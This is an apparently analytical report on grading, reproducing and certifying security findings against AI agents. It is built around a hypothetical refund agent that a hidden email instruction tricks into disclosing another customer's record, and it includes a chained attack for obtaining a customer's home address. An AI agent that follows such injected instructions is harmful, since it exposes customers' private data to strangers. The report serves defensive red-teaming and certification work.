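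This stability also narrows the range of scores. If the factors stay the same, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 5.4 on the refund agent, so no unmitigated finding can be low. OWASP's own ten examples show the same narrowing. CVSS rates three of them critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and the other three high. In the mildest example, an attacker gradually gets an online assistant to give inaccurate results, and the score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP replies that such a large increase shows that the agent's freedom is the main problem, so the owner should restrict its tools, memory or autonomy instead of patching the flaw. That is good advice on repairs, but a retailer with thirty-one findings also needs the grades to distinguish between them, and AIVSS does this less well the more autonomous the agent is.

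OWASP warns against reading too much into the decimals. The scores rank findings, but equal gaps between scores don't represent equal differences in severity, so nobody should average them or treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4. The severity class is what matters, which makes judgements near a class boundary more important.

### Microsoft's classes

Microsoft grades severity with a short table instead of a formula. It announced the table in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The table's classes appear to remain in force, because Marshall, Parikh and colleagues' guide to sorting AI flaws (2019) still referred to them in March 2026.

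Microsoft grades prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether a user has to do anything. An attack that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions for another user is "critical" if it needs no clicks and "important" if it needs one or more. Microsoft treats attacks that can only influence what the model writes as content issues and assesses them separately. The hidden instruction is critical because it makes the agent send another customer's record without any user clicking anything.

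Two engineers will probably agree on such a grade sooner than on eleven metrics, but the table is coarse. If an employee had to approve each reply and clicked "approve" without reading it, a strict grader would lower the class to "important", even though the customer's address would still reach the stranger. Microsoft also excludes attacks that only extract the system's instructions, so a leak of the refund agent's rules would get no grade, although it could help the attacker write a better email.

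### A plain rule for critical findings

None of the three schemes covers all five things that a grade should reflect.

| What the grade should reflect | CVSS base score | AIVSS | Microsoft, for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Six impact metrics | As in CVSS | Data theft and privileged actions |
| Reversibility | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Number of people affected | No effect | No effect | No effect |
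| Attacker's access and skill | Five metrics | As in CVSS | Clicks needed and ease of exploitation |
| Reach of the agent's permissions | Impact on other systems | Adds tools, autonomy and identity | Only through the harm |

For an agent that acts without approval, reversibility is the most serious omission because nobody has a chance to stop the harm before it happens. To account for reversibility, the rest of this report calls a finding "critical" if an outsider without credentials can use it to cause serious harm that cannot be undone.

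An outsider without credentials is anyone who has only what the public can get, including a customer account that anyone can open. Harm is serious if it exposes another person's confidential data, endangers someone's health or safety, or costs more than the system's owner has said it can absorb. Harm cannot be undone if the owner has no way to restore the earlier situation.

The customer record alone makes the hidden instruction critical. The 480-dollar refund is not critical by itself, since the retailer can absorb the loss. If the refund tool had no limit and the agent could empty the retailer's account overnight, the refund would be critical too.

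The rule for critical findings is narrower than a score, so it leaves out some serious ones. For example, an employee needs a login to copy the whole customer database through the agent, so that finding is not critical, however much harm the copying does. The retailer should still grade it high, the next grade down. The retailer can use CVSS or AIVSS to sort findings below critical, where a mistake matters less.

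### How graders come to disagree

Lakera, a company that sells AI security, says that CVSS scores vary with the analyst but gives no figures. OWASP's worked examples show how this can happen, because several of them don't fit FIRST's definitions:

- In the case of the gradually misled assistant, OWASP says that the attack requires user interaction because the attacker has to hold a conversation. FIRST counts only people other than the attacker.
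- In an example where one message makes a series of agents fail, OWASP rates the complexity as high because the attacker must know the system's internal logic. FIRST tells graders to assume that he does.
- OWASP also gives high complexity to a deepfake video call because it takes skill and resources. FIRST reserves that value for attacks that have to get round security measures or obtain a secret.

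All three choices lower the CVSS score. These mistakes appear even in a guide to scoring, so a retailer's engineers can expect to make similar ones.

Two graders should therefore choose the metrics separately and compare them before either calculates a score. They can easily discuss a disagreement about one metric, but they can't tell from two final scores, such as 9.3 and 8.7, why they disagree. They should also record how they settled each disagreement. If they decide that an account anyone can open counts as no privilege, they should apply the same reading to every later finding.

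### Chains of minor findings

The umbrella attack used weaknesses in four layers, but it cost the retailer 960 dollars and exposed nobody, so it is not critical. Other chains are. Suppose the retailer has restricted the lookup tool to records that belong to the address receiving the reply, and the testers then report three small problems:

- The agent tells anyone who asks whether an email address belongs to a customer.
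- If a stranger mentions a customer's order, the agent files what he writes in her case notes.
- The lookup tool treats any email address in a customer's notes as hers, so that people with two addresses can use both.

Each of the three findings looks minor, and the third is a convenience that works as designed. But a stranger can use them together to get a woman's home address without any credentials. He confirms that she is a customer, writes that she "now also uses" his email address, and then requests her record from that address.

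Under Microsoft's severity classes for Windows, a flaw that combines with intended behaviour to produce a more serious class of flaw gets the higher class. The testers can apply the same idea to the refund agent by recording the chain as a separate finding. They would grade its harm by the final result, and its access requirement by everything the attacker needs from start to finish. The three smaller findings keep their own grades, so readers can see what the chain consists of.

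This approach could make every finding critical, because an imaginative tester can connect almost any weakness to a disaster. FIRST asks graders to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. For an agent, the testers should carry out the whole attack chain at least once. If they manage only the first two steps, the outcome is still a suspicion, and they should investigate it before grading the finding.

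A new finding can also supply a step missing from an earlier attack chain, so testers should check for this whenever they add one. OWASP recommends that reassessments examine how an agent's parts interact as well as each part alone.

### Harm that security scores leave out

FIRST states that CVSS does not cover the number of customers affected, the money lost, threats to life or property, or damage to reputation. FIRST leaves these to each organisation's own risk process. This division makes sense for ordinary software because the maker of a database can't know whether a customer will use it for recipes or medical records. A certifier of one configured agent knows what the agent is for, so it has no reason to leave these factors out of the severity grade.

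Some harm doesn't involve an attacker. Suppose a customer asks whether she can keep using a charger that the retailer has recalled, and the refund agent says yes. The charger could start a fire, but CVSS has nothing to score because nobody exploited anything, and Microsoft would treat the reply as a content issue. The plain rule covers this case if an ordinary customer counts as an outsider, because her question is enough to cause serious, irreversible harm.

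Unfair treatment is harder to grade. Suppose the agent refuses valid refunds more often when customers write in poor English. Each affected customer loses perhaps 40 dollars and can get it back once somebody notices, so no single case is severe. Across thousands of customers, though, these refusals may do more harm than the hidden instruction. The testers should report how many people such a finding affects and have someone outside the security team judge its severity, since a vulnerability score would make it look trivial.

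### The pressure to downgrade

A critical grade can delay a release, so the retailer has a reason to argue for a lower one. These negotiations rarely leave a public record, so it is hard to tell how common they are. But the grading schemes show which points the retailer would dispute first.

The easiest way to argue down an AIVSS score is to claim the reduction for existing defences. Partial defences multiply the score by 0.83 and strong ones by 0.67. Since no score can exceed 10 before this step, a finding with partial defences gets at most 8.3, which is high, and one with strong defences at most 6.7, which is medium. The hidden instruction would fall from 9.7 to 8.0 if the retailer got credit for partial defences. OWASP describes partial defences as incomplete, not reliably enforceable or not tested against realistic attacks, which is true of almost any filter, so the retailer would cite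 that description to claim the reduction. The testers should respond by citing OWASP's instruction to assume no reduction unless graders can demonstrate effective, validated defences. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

A certifier should score a working attack almost as high as one already in use, even if nobody has publicized it. OWASP does this, scoring a working example at 0.97, because attacks written in ordinary language need little preparation. The retailer could also cite the CVSS threat metrics to argue for a lower score, since nobody has published the hidden instruction and no criminal is known to have used it. Both may be true, but the testers have shown that it works, and a stranger could write a similar email tomorrow.

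FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the vector along with the score. The vector helps buyers notice quiet downgrades, because they can see that "privileges required" changed from none to low and ask why. The report should also keep the testers' original grade next to any later one, with the evidence for the change and the name of the person who made it. A promise to add a filter doesn't count as evidence, but if the retailer says that an existing filter stops the attack, the testers can switch it on and resend the email.

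### Why severity should not depend on how often the attack works

Many risk scores combine severity and likelihood into one number. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a composite score for AI systems that multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the setting. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The scheme grades jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it adds severity and likelihood instead of multiplying them. It is open for comment until 21 December 2026.

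The Forum's draft has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Two measure severity, meaning how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use. The score for added capability limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the final class, so a harmless trick can't rank high just because it is easy. The scheme would not suit the refund agent, because using an email to steal a customer record gives nobody a new cyber capability. The Forum also advises against relying on the draft yet.

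Multiplying impact by likelihood works well for events that happen by chance, such as hardware failures, because a fault half as likely causes half the expected damage. An attacker, however, chooses when to strike and can try again. Suppose the leak of a customer record has an impact of 10 and succeeds with 2% of the attacker's emails, while the rude reply has an impact of 1 and occurs half the time. The products are 0.2 and 0.5, so the rude reply ranks higher, even though an attacker who keeps sending emails needs only one success to get a record.

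Success rate and severity also change for different reasons. A reworded email or a new model version can shift the success rate, while severity depends on what the agent can reach and what happens to the people affected. If both go into one score, a reader can't tell whether a fall from 9 to 6 means the attack does less harm or only fails more often.

CVSS mostly leaves an attack's success rate out of its severity score. FIRST says that attack complexity does not depend on the time or number of attempts an attacker needs. But the attack requirements metric covers attacks that must win a race against another process and may need several tries. A grader could reasonably apply this to an injection that works once in fifty emails, which would lower its score. It is better to set attack requirements to "none" for every injection that needs no special conditions, and to report the success rate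 separately.

The retailer still needs both the grade and the success rate to decide what to repair first. If two findings are critical, it makes sense to start with the one whose attack works on every second email. But if the supplier's next model follows the hidden instruction only half as often, the retailer should update the rate and leave the grade at critical.

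## Establishing that a finding is reproducible

Suppose a tester emails a retailer's refund agent a complaint with hidden text that makes the agent send him another customer's record. When he sends the same email again, the agent answers the complaint and discloses nothing. The retailer's engineers may call the first result a fluke, while the tester may assume the attack will eventually work again. To settle the disagreement, someone has to repeat the attack under recorded conditions and count the successes. The share of trials in which the finding recurs is its reproduction rate.

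### Why the same email works only sometimes

A language model generates its output piece by piece, usually picking each piece by a weighted random draw. One draw may decide whether the agent looks up a second customer, and everything the agent does afterward depends on the result.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make an agent's results reproducible. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. With identical settings, the share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and a temperature of zero made the results no steadier. The causes include rounding in parallel calculations, differences in hardware and how a server groups requests. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their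 text and then followed different strategies.

A temperature of zero can also change the rate itself. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual setting and 20.4% at zero. Testers should therefore keep the refund agent at the temperature it uses in live operation, even if another setting would make their finding easier to repeat.

Tool outputs change too. An order that was in transit on Monday may have arrived by Thursday, so the agent reads a different record and reasons differently about the complaint. Some attacks prevent their own repetition. For example, a refund tool that has paid for an order may reject a second claim on it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports very different outcomes from three runs of one model on the same office task and attributes this to path dependence, meaning that early steps determine what later steps have to work with.

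The agent's memory has a similar effect. If the agent saves a case note about a suspicious request during the first attempt, it is warier on the second. In the umbrella attack, the notes helped the attacker instead.

Finally, a supplier may update the model without changing its name. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges but recorded only a general name for them. The transcripts later showed that 87 of the 90 sets of answers came from one version of Claude Sonnet and three from another. If the refund agent disclosed a record on Monday and refuses fifty times on Thursday, testers without a version record can't tell whether the model was updated or the results differed by chance.

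To find out why a result varies between runs, testers can hold one thing constant at a time. They can feed the agent the recorded tool outputs, restore the case notes and pin the model version. If the result still varies with all of these fixed, the remaining cause is randomness in the model and its servers.

### What another team needs to repeat the attack

| Record | For the refund agent | What goes wrong without it |
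|---|---|---|
| Versions | Dated model name, tool code, temperature and other settings | The second team tests a different agent |
| Prompts | The retailer's full instructions and the raw source of the email | A screenshot of the email omits the hidden line |
| Permissions | Which records the lookup tool opens, and the refund limit | A restricted tool blocks the attack whatever the model does |
| Environment state | Customer records, order status, case notes, date and time | The agent sees different facts |
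| Full action log | Every tool call with its inputs and result, and every reply, including those from failed trials | Nobody can see where the runs diverged |
| Scoring rule | "The reply contains data from a record that is not the sender's" | One team counts a lookup as a success, the other only a disclosure |
| Number of trials | How many the testers planned, ran and excluded, and what they reset in between | One success in five looks the same as one in 500 |

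Chouldechova and colleagues found that analysts often can't correct a badly defined success rate afterwards unless the experiment was logged in great detail. The researchers had to run new experiments because existing logs were insufficient.

Testers should fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who stops at the first success might report one success in three emails, or 33%, for an attack that works 2% of the time. The run that revealed the finding shouldn't count towards the rate either, because nobody would be repeating the attack if that run had failed. If the tester then sends 50 new emails and gets one record, the rate is 2%. Including the first success would make it two in 51, or 3.9%.

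A simple way to check the record is to have someone who has never seen the attack try to reproduce it. Every question she has to ask the finder points to a gap in the record. Since a good record also contains working instructions for stealing customer data, the testers should limit who gets it.

### A ladder for the strength of the evidence

The following ladder ranks findings by how well testers have supported them, regardless of severity. It is a synthesis rather than an established standard.

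| Rung | What has happened | What the report can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed once | One complete log shows it | The agent did this |
| 2. Repeated by the finder | It occurred again in a stated number of fresh trials | It recurs, at roughly this rate, in this set-up |
| 3. Repeated by a second team | Others got it to occur in their own copy, using only the record | It doesn't depend on something the finder did or left behind |
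| 4. Repeated across variants | It also occurs with other wordings, customers or orders | The weakness is wider than one email |

A second team can easily run too few trials. If the attack's true success rate is 2%, a team that sends ten emails has an 82% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^10). It needs to send 149 emails for a 95% chance of at least one. A team that couldn't rebuild the original conditions should report that the finding is untested, not that the repetition failed. Naik and colleagues make the same distinction in their scheme, where a requirement that nobody could check is "undetermined" and a requirement fails only if the evidence contradicts it.

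The fourth rung can change the rate considerably. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewordings of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If an email works 2% of the time, a slightly reworded version may work far more often. Testers who try many variants should run fresh trials of the best one before reporting its rate, because the best result among many is partly due to luck.

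Some programmes accept a finding only if it reproduces at a high rate. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bug bounty in March that accepts reports of prompt injection against its agents only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This threshold is sensible for a company that has to sort reports from the public. A certifier who adopted it would reject the 2% finding, even though an attacker could use that finding to collect customer records.

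### What one success in 50 trials shows

One success in 50 is weak evidence that the rate is exactly 2%. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −1.9% to 5.9%, and a negative rate makes no sense. The Wilson interval works better for small counts. With an observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

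For p = 0.02 and n = 50, this is (0.0584 ± 0.0546) / 1.0768, or about 0.4% to 10.5%. The tester's result is consistent with the attack working anywhere from about once in 280 emails to once in ten.

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If each of N independent emails works with probability p, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 2% success rate and 100 emails, this is about 87%. At the low end of the Wilson interval it is still about 30%, and at the high end success is almost certain.

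Sending a hundred emails costs the attacker almost nothing, so the low success rate is no reason to lower the severity of this finding. The low rate would deter him more if each attempt required a 400-dollar purchase. The retailer could block a sender after three failed attempts, which would reduce the attacker's chance of success to about 6%, but only if he can't open another email account. Someone has to test whether he can before the retailer relies on the block.

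### What no success in 300 trials shows

Suppose the testers try a different hidden instruction 300 times and it never works. They can ask how high the true rate could be before such a clean result became implausible. If "implausible" means a probability below 5%, the limit is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/300, or 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

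The same reasoning gives the number of trials a strong claim requires. Suppose the retailer wants 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. For each of those attempts, the testers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, trials without a disclosure. If the attacker can send 100 emails, they need about 5,840 such trials. Human testers usually need software to run that many.

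### When trials are not independent

Both calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another. For the refund agent, several things could break this assumption:

- Case notes carry information from one email to the next.
- The retailer's fraud team notices the first attempts and blocks the sender.
- The attacker reads each reply and improves his next email.
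- All trials on one afternoon share the same model version, server load and order data.

An attacker who learns does better than the formula predicts, but one who merely repeats himself does worse if his attempts share the same conditions. Suppose the agent discloses the record whenever the order database is down, which happens on 2% of days, and at no other time. The average rate is still 2%, but an attacker who sends 100 emails in one day has a 2% chance of success instead of 87%. If he sends one email a day for 100 days, and the outages are independent, his chance is 87% again.

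A clean result is also weaker evidence when trials share conditions. Suppose the testers run their 300 trials in six batches of 50, and results within a batch have a correlation of only 0.1. By the formula for correlated reviewers, each batch counts as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5 independent trials. The 300 trials then count as roughly 51, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% instead of 1%. Testers should therefore spread their trials over several days. If the attack depends on memory, the whole sequence of emails counts as one trial.

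### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways to make a chat model answer harmful requests. The first method produced 392 answers to each request, and a request effectively counted as a success if any of them was harmful, while the second method produced only one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the first method is better.

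They also sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without any attack method. With 50 tries per request and very random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% against that model, though with a different judge. This suggests that before testers of the refund agent credit a hidden instruction with a successful attack, they should send a plain request for another customer's record as a baseline, as many times as they tried the instruction.

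Making more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. A tester who tries each method only once per request may therefore misjudge which is more dangerous when an attacker can try many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared a trained attacker with a crude method that randomly changes letters and capitals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker did better with one attempt per request, but the crude method had overtaken it by 15 attempts. According to one of the two judges, the crude method had succeeded on 93% of the requests after 1,000 attempts, and the trained attacker on 75%.

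Small differences between low rates take many trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model halves the rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the retailer would need about 2,300 trials on each model. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before testing. They warn that developers often report a gain of two or three percentage points in a single benchmark run as progress when it may be noise.

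### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that tests imitating ordinary use can measure how common a behaviour is, but become imprecise when it is rare enough. Angell and colleagues show that trying each request only once can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be false alarms, since errors in judging the answers add up over so many tries.

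Ten thousand tries per request take a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the original writes a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version writes it once in ten. Each occurrence in the unsafe version then counts as 0.001 of a harmful reply. If it occurs 50 times in 500 tries, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's rate. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have.

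Feng, Liu and colleagues need only the counts of successes and failures. A naive forecast assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. The rule of three shows why this is wrong, since such a request could still have a rate of 3%. They instead assume that the rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fit it to the data. If a share A of the requests has succeeded within n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is:

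1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

The fitted number α describes how quickly the share of requests that have not yet worked falls as attempts increase. If 40% of the hostile emails work at least once within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. Across twelve combinations of attacker, model and judge, forecasts for 1,000 attempts made from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The tests used chat models and 159 harmful requests, so nobody knows yet whether the curve fits agents with tools.

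The retailer will also receive emails that nobody has written yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimate how dangerous the worst of many future requests will be. They measure the probability p that each test request succeeds and use only the ten highest values. At this extreme, the negative logarithm of p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

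For example, suppose the worst of 100 emails works once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the success probability has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or to 0.75 times its earlier value. If the pattern holds, it falls to 5.2 for 10,000 emails and 3.9 for 100,000, which means success probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. The retailer would learn that an email with a 2% success rate probably exists without anyone having to find it first.

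The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They are useful for deciding whether to keep testing, but too rough to prove that an agent is safe. They also assume that future requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecast will tend to be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked.

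Testers with a fixed budget must also decide which attacks to run more times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that have not yet caused a failure, using the first few results and what the prompts have in common. If two emails about late parcels have worked, a third that did not work in five trials is a better candidate for another 500 than an email of a type that has never worked.

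### When assessors reach different conclusions

Two assessors may disagree about what a finding means even when it recurs reliably. AgentStripes gives some evidence of why. The scheme places a released version of an agent on one of eight levels, based on how well its developers have built in safeguards such as time limits. Three language models read a selection of the agent's files and rate 40 capabilities, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level.

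Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents. A second panel that judged the same selection of files gave 27 of the agents the same level. In a separate comparison of 22 agents, the selection of files changed for most agents as well as the panel, and the panels agreed on only 11.

Almost all the agents were at one of the two lowest levels, so panels would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 with the same files and 0.09 with changed files. In the latter case, the panels agreed about 50% of the time, but chance alone would have produced agreement about 45% of the time.

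When both panels of judges rated a capability, they gave the same rating 84% of the time, even when the files had changed. But one panel often couldn't rate a capability because the relevant file was missing from its selection, and a single missing rating on a required capability can keep the overall level down. In every such case the researchers examined in the main panel, the agent's files contained the missing material.

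The scheme's developers ran this test on language models from one family, and it concerned engineering quality rather than attacks, so it can't show how often human red teamers would agree. The mechanism still applies to the refund agent. An engineer who has seen only the agent's polite reply and a tester who has seen the log of its lookups will grade the same incident differently, and discussing severity metrics won't help. Both should first get the same complete record and grade it separately. If they still disagree, the cause is their judgement or the wording of the scheme. A certifier that reports how often its assessors agree should say whether they saw the same evidence.

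### A serious event that nobody can repeat

Suppose the live agent's log shows that it emailed a customer's record to a stranger one night in March. The testers rebuild the conditions as well as they can and send the agent the stranger's email 600 times, and it never discloses the record. By the rule of three, the rate of disclosure under the rebuilt conditions is probably below 0.5%. These results don't show that the March disclosure never happened, because an agent that handles 200,000 emails a year and fails once would almost certainly get through 600 trials without failing.

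The retailer should first confirm the event from a source the agent can't change, such as the mail provider's copy of the message. If the copy exists, the agent disclosed the record, and the finding belongs on the first rung, with its severity based on the harm. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which can show that a behaviour is possible without measuring its rate. The report should give the rate as unknown and list the failed attempts to repeat the event. If the mail provider has no trace of the message, the finding is unconfirmed, and the testers need to examine the log.

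The evidence may disappear quickly, so the retailer should save the case notes, order data and tool outputs from that night. Before the model's supplier deletes its records, the retailer should also ask which version was running.

Testers can then restart the agent from different points in the log. If they restart it just before it looked up the wrong customer, and it repeats the lookup in 20 of 50 restarts, the rare step came earlier. Perhaps it was an unusual search result, which they can now investigate directly. This works only if the log contains everything in the model's context, including any reasoning the supplier hides.

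A supplier with access to the model's internals can also search for rare outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling on a fixed prompt and notes that the search may reveal specific ways the model can fail. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing probable transcripts of a given rare behaviour. In that comparison, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. This baseline is little help when 600 trials have produced no example. Even a successful search would yield a plausible route to the disclosure, which may not be the one the agent took in March.

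The retailer can limit the harm before it knows the cause by immediately restricting the lookup tool to the recipient's own records.

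## Why an open critical finding should block deployment

The testers rated the hidden instruction critical and found that it works with about 2% of emails. The refund agent has passed nearly all its other tests, and the head of customer service still wants to release it in November. The retailer and the certifier must decide whether one critical finding should block the release.

No system should have approved status for deployment while a critical finding is open within its operating envelope. A finding is critical if it lets an outsider without credentials cause serious, irreversible harm, and it stays open until new tests confirm that the attack no longer works. It is within the operating envelope if the attack works with the uses, tools, permissions and limits that the retailer wants to release. The certifier should apply the same rule to the certificate.

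Severity does not depend on the success rate, so a critical finding should block approval even if the attack works only 2% of the time. A single well-documented disclosure is also enough, even if nobody can reproduce it. A suspicion alone is not enough to block approval, but the testers should resolve it before anyone decides on the release.

The rule sets a minimum. An agent without critical findings may still be a bad product, and thirty lesser faults may justify a delay. The rule also allows some uses of an agent that has a critical finding. If the retailer removes the permission that makes the attack harmful, the finding is outside the new envelope and no longer blocks deployment.

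### One failure among a hundred tests

Instead of blocking deployment over any open critical finding, a certifier could require a minimum overall pass rate. For example, it might run 100 tests on each of two versions of the refund agent and approve any version that passes at least 95.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 98 | 90 |
| Tests failed | One rude reply, and one hidden instruction that gets another customer's record | Ten replies that are rude or give a wrong delivery date |
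| With a 95% pass mark | Approved | Rejected |
| Under the blocking rule | Not approved | Can be approved if the retailer accepts the lesser faults |

The version that gives customer records to strangers has the higher average. The certifier could give the leak test more weight. If that test counts five times as much as each of the others, version A scores 98 out of 104, or 94.2%, and fails. But if the developer persuades the certifier to add 900 easy tests and version A passes them all, its score rises to 998 out of 1,004, or 99.4%. The leak test would then need a weight of 52 to stop the approval. Under a blocking rule, the leak would stop the approval regardless of how many easy tests were added.

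Under this rule, one mistaken verdict can decide the outcome, much as a single missing rating could hold down an agent's level in AgentStripes. A certifier should therefore check the evidence for a critical finding especially carefully. Averages are still useful for comparing ordinary performance, such as how often two versions give the right delivery date.

A high pass rate should not offset a critical finding, because good results on other tests do not compensate the person who is harmed. A customer whose address reaches a stranger gains nothing from the 98 tests that went well. Companies do accept some risk to other people, as carmakers do when they sell cars knowing that some will crash. But a retailer that deploys an agent despite knowing a specific, fixable way to steal customer records through it is closer to a carmaker selling a car with a brake fault it has already found.

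An average can also understate the damage because attackers reuse methods that work rather than choosing at random. If a thousand hostile emails were spread evenly over the 100 kinds of attack in the test, ten would contain the hidden instruction, and at a 2% success rate they would probably get no records. An attacker who has discovered that the instruction works will put it in all thousand emails and can expect to get about 20 records.

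Certifying an agent with an open critical finding increases the danger, because people who never see the test report rely on the certificate. A buyer may connect the agent to customer records, and an insurer may charge less to cover it. The certifier could mention the finding on the certificate, but a description precise enough to protect buyers would also help attackers, and a vague one would not tell buyers what to do. It is better to withhold the certificate until the finding is resolved.

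Finally, the retailer should adopt the rule early. By November it will have paid for the development and promised the board a date, so any argument for an exception will seem more persuasive than it did in spring. The Financial Stability Board, in its June 2026 consultation report, says it is generally better to set performance thresholds before seeing the results. It concedes that this may be harder for agents, because assessors have to judge whether the agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. A blocking rule avoids part of this difficulty, since the retailer only has to define in advance which harm is unacceptable.

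AIUC-1's certification process comes close to such a rule. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes a testing stage in which the parties identify and repair potential vulnerabilities before certification. It describes the intended outcome, but not what AIUC does if a company cannot repair a critical weakness or disputes its grade. A buyer should ask AIUC for a written answer.

### The precedent in Common Criteria

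Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under its evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators give each part of their work a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive, and the product passes only if all of them become passes, so an inconclusive verdict blocks a pass just as a fail does.

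At the lowest level of vulnerability assessment, evaluators search public sources for potential weaknesses in the product and then attack it. The evaluation fails if the product, in its operating environment, has "vulnerabilities exploitable by an attacker possessing less than Enhanced-Basic attack potential". Attack potential combines the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. FMV, which runs the Swedish certification body, lists the categories as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High, so "less than Enhanced-Basic" means Basic.

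A pass covers only attackers of a stated strength. If only a stronger attacker could exploit a weakness, evaluators report it as "residual" and it doesn't fail the product. FMV requires them to report only the residual weaknesses in the next category up, because they would rarely recognise the more difficult ones.

The hidden instruction requires an email account and a few ordinary sentences, so it would almost certainly count as Basic. The refund agent would still fail even though the attack works with only 2% of emails, because Common Criteria allows evaluators to extrapolate from a first test when it shows that repeated attempts will probably succeed after a certain number.

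Evaluators can also set aside a weakness that attackers cannot exploit in the product's operating environment. The methodology's example is a product that someone could tamper with, installed where only authorised users can reach it. The evaluators must record why they excluded the weakness. For the refund agent, a mail server that removes hidden text might justify an exclusion, if testers confirmed that it stops the attack. A certificate issued on that basis would be valid only for buyers whose mail servers also remove hidden text.

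ND iTC, the group that writes Common Criteria requirements for network devices, makes the overall verdict a fail unless evaluators successfully complete every required activity. It allows rare modifications, but only if the certification body agrees, so developers can't grant themselves exceptions.

Common Criteria is stricter than the rule for agents in one respect, because it fails a product for any exploitable breach of its stated security requirements, however small the damage. If those requirements prohibited unauthorised refunds, the refund agent would fail for the 480-dollar payment alone. But a product that fails is only denied a certificate, and a company may still buy and use it.

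The precedent shows that evaluators can apply a blocking rule to real products, but not that the rule makes those products safer. The rule may also suit a firewall better than an agent, because a firewall's maker can usually fix a specific programming error, while nobody knows how to make a language model fully resistant to prompt injection.

### If every agent can be tricked

The most serious objection to the rule is that it will prevent any useful agent from being approved. Contestants in the spring 2025 competition defeated every model, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked. Testers with enough time will probably find an injection that works against any current model. If each one blocks approval, companies will either ignore the rule or stop looking for injections.

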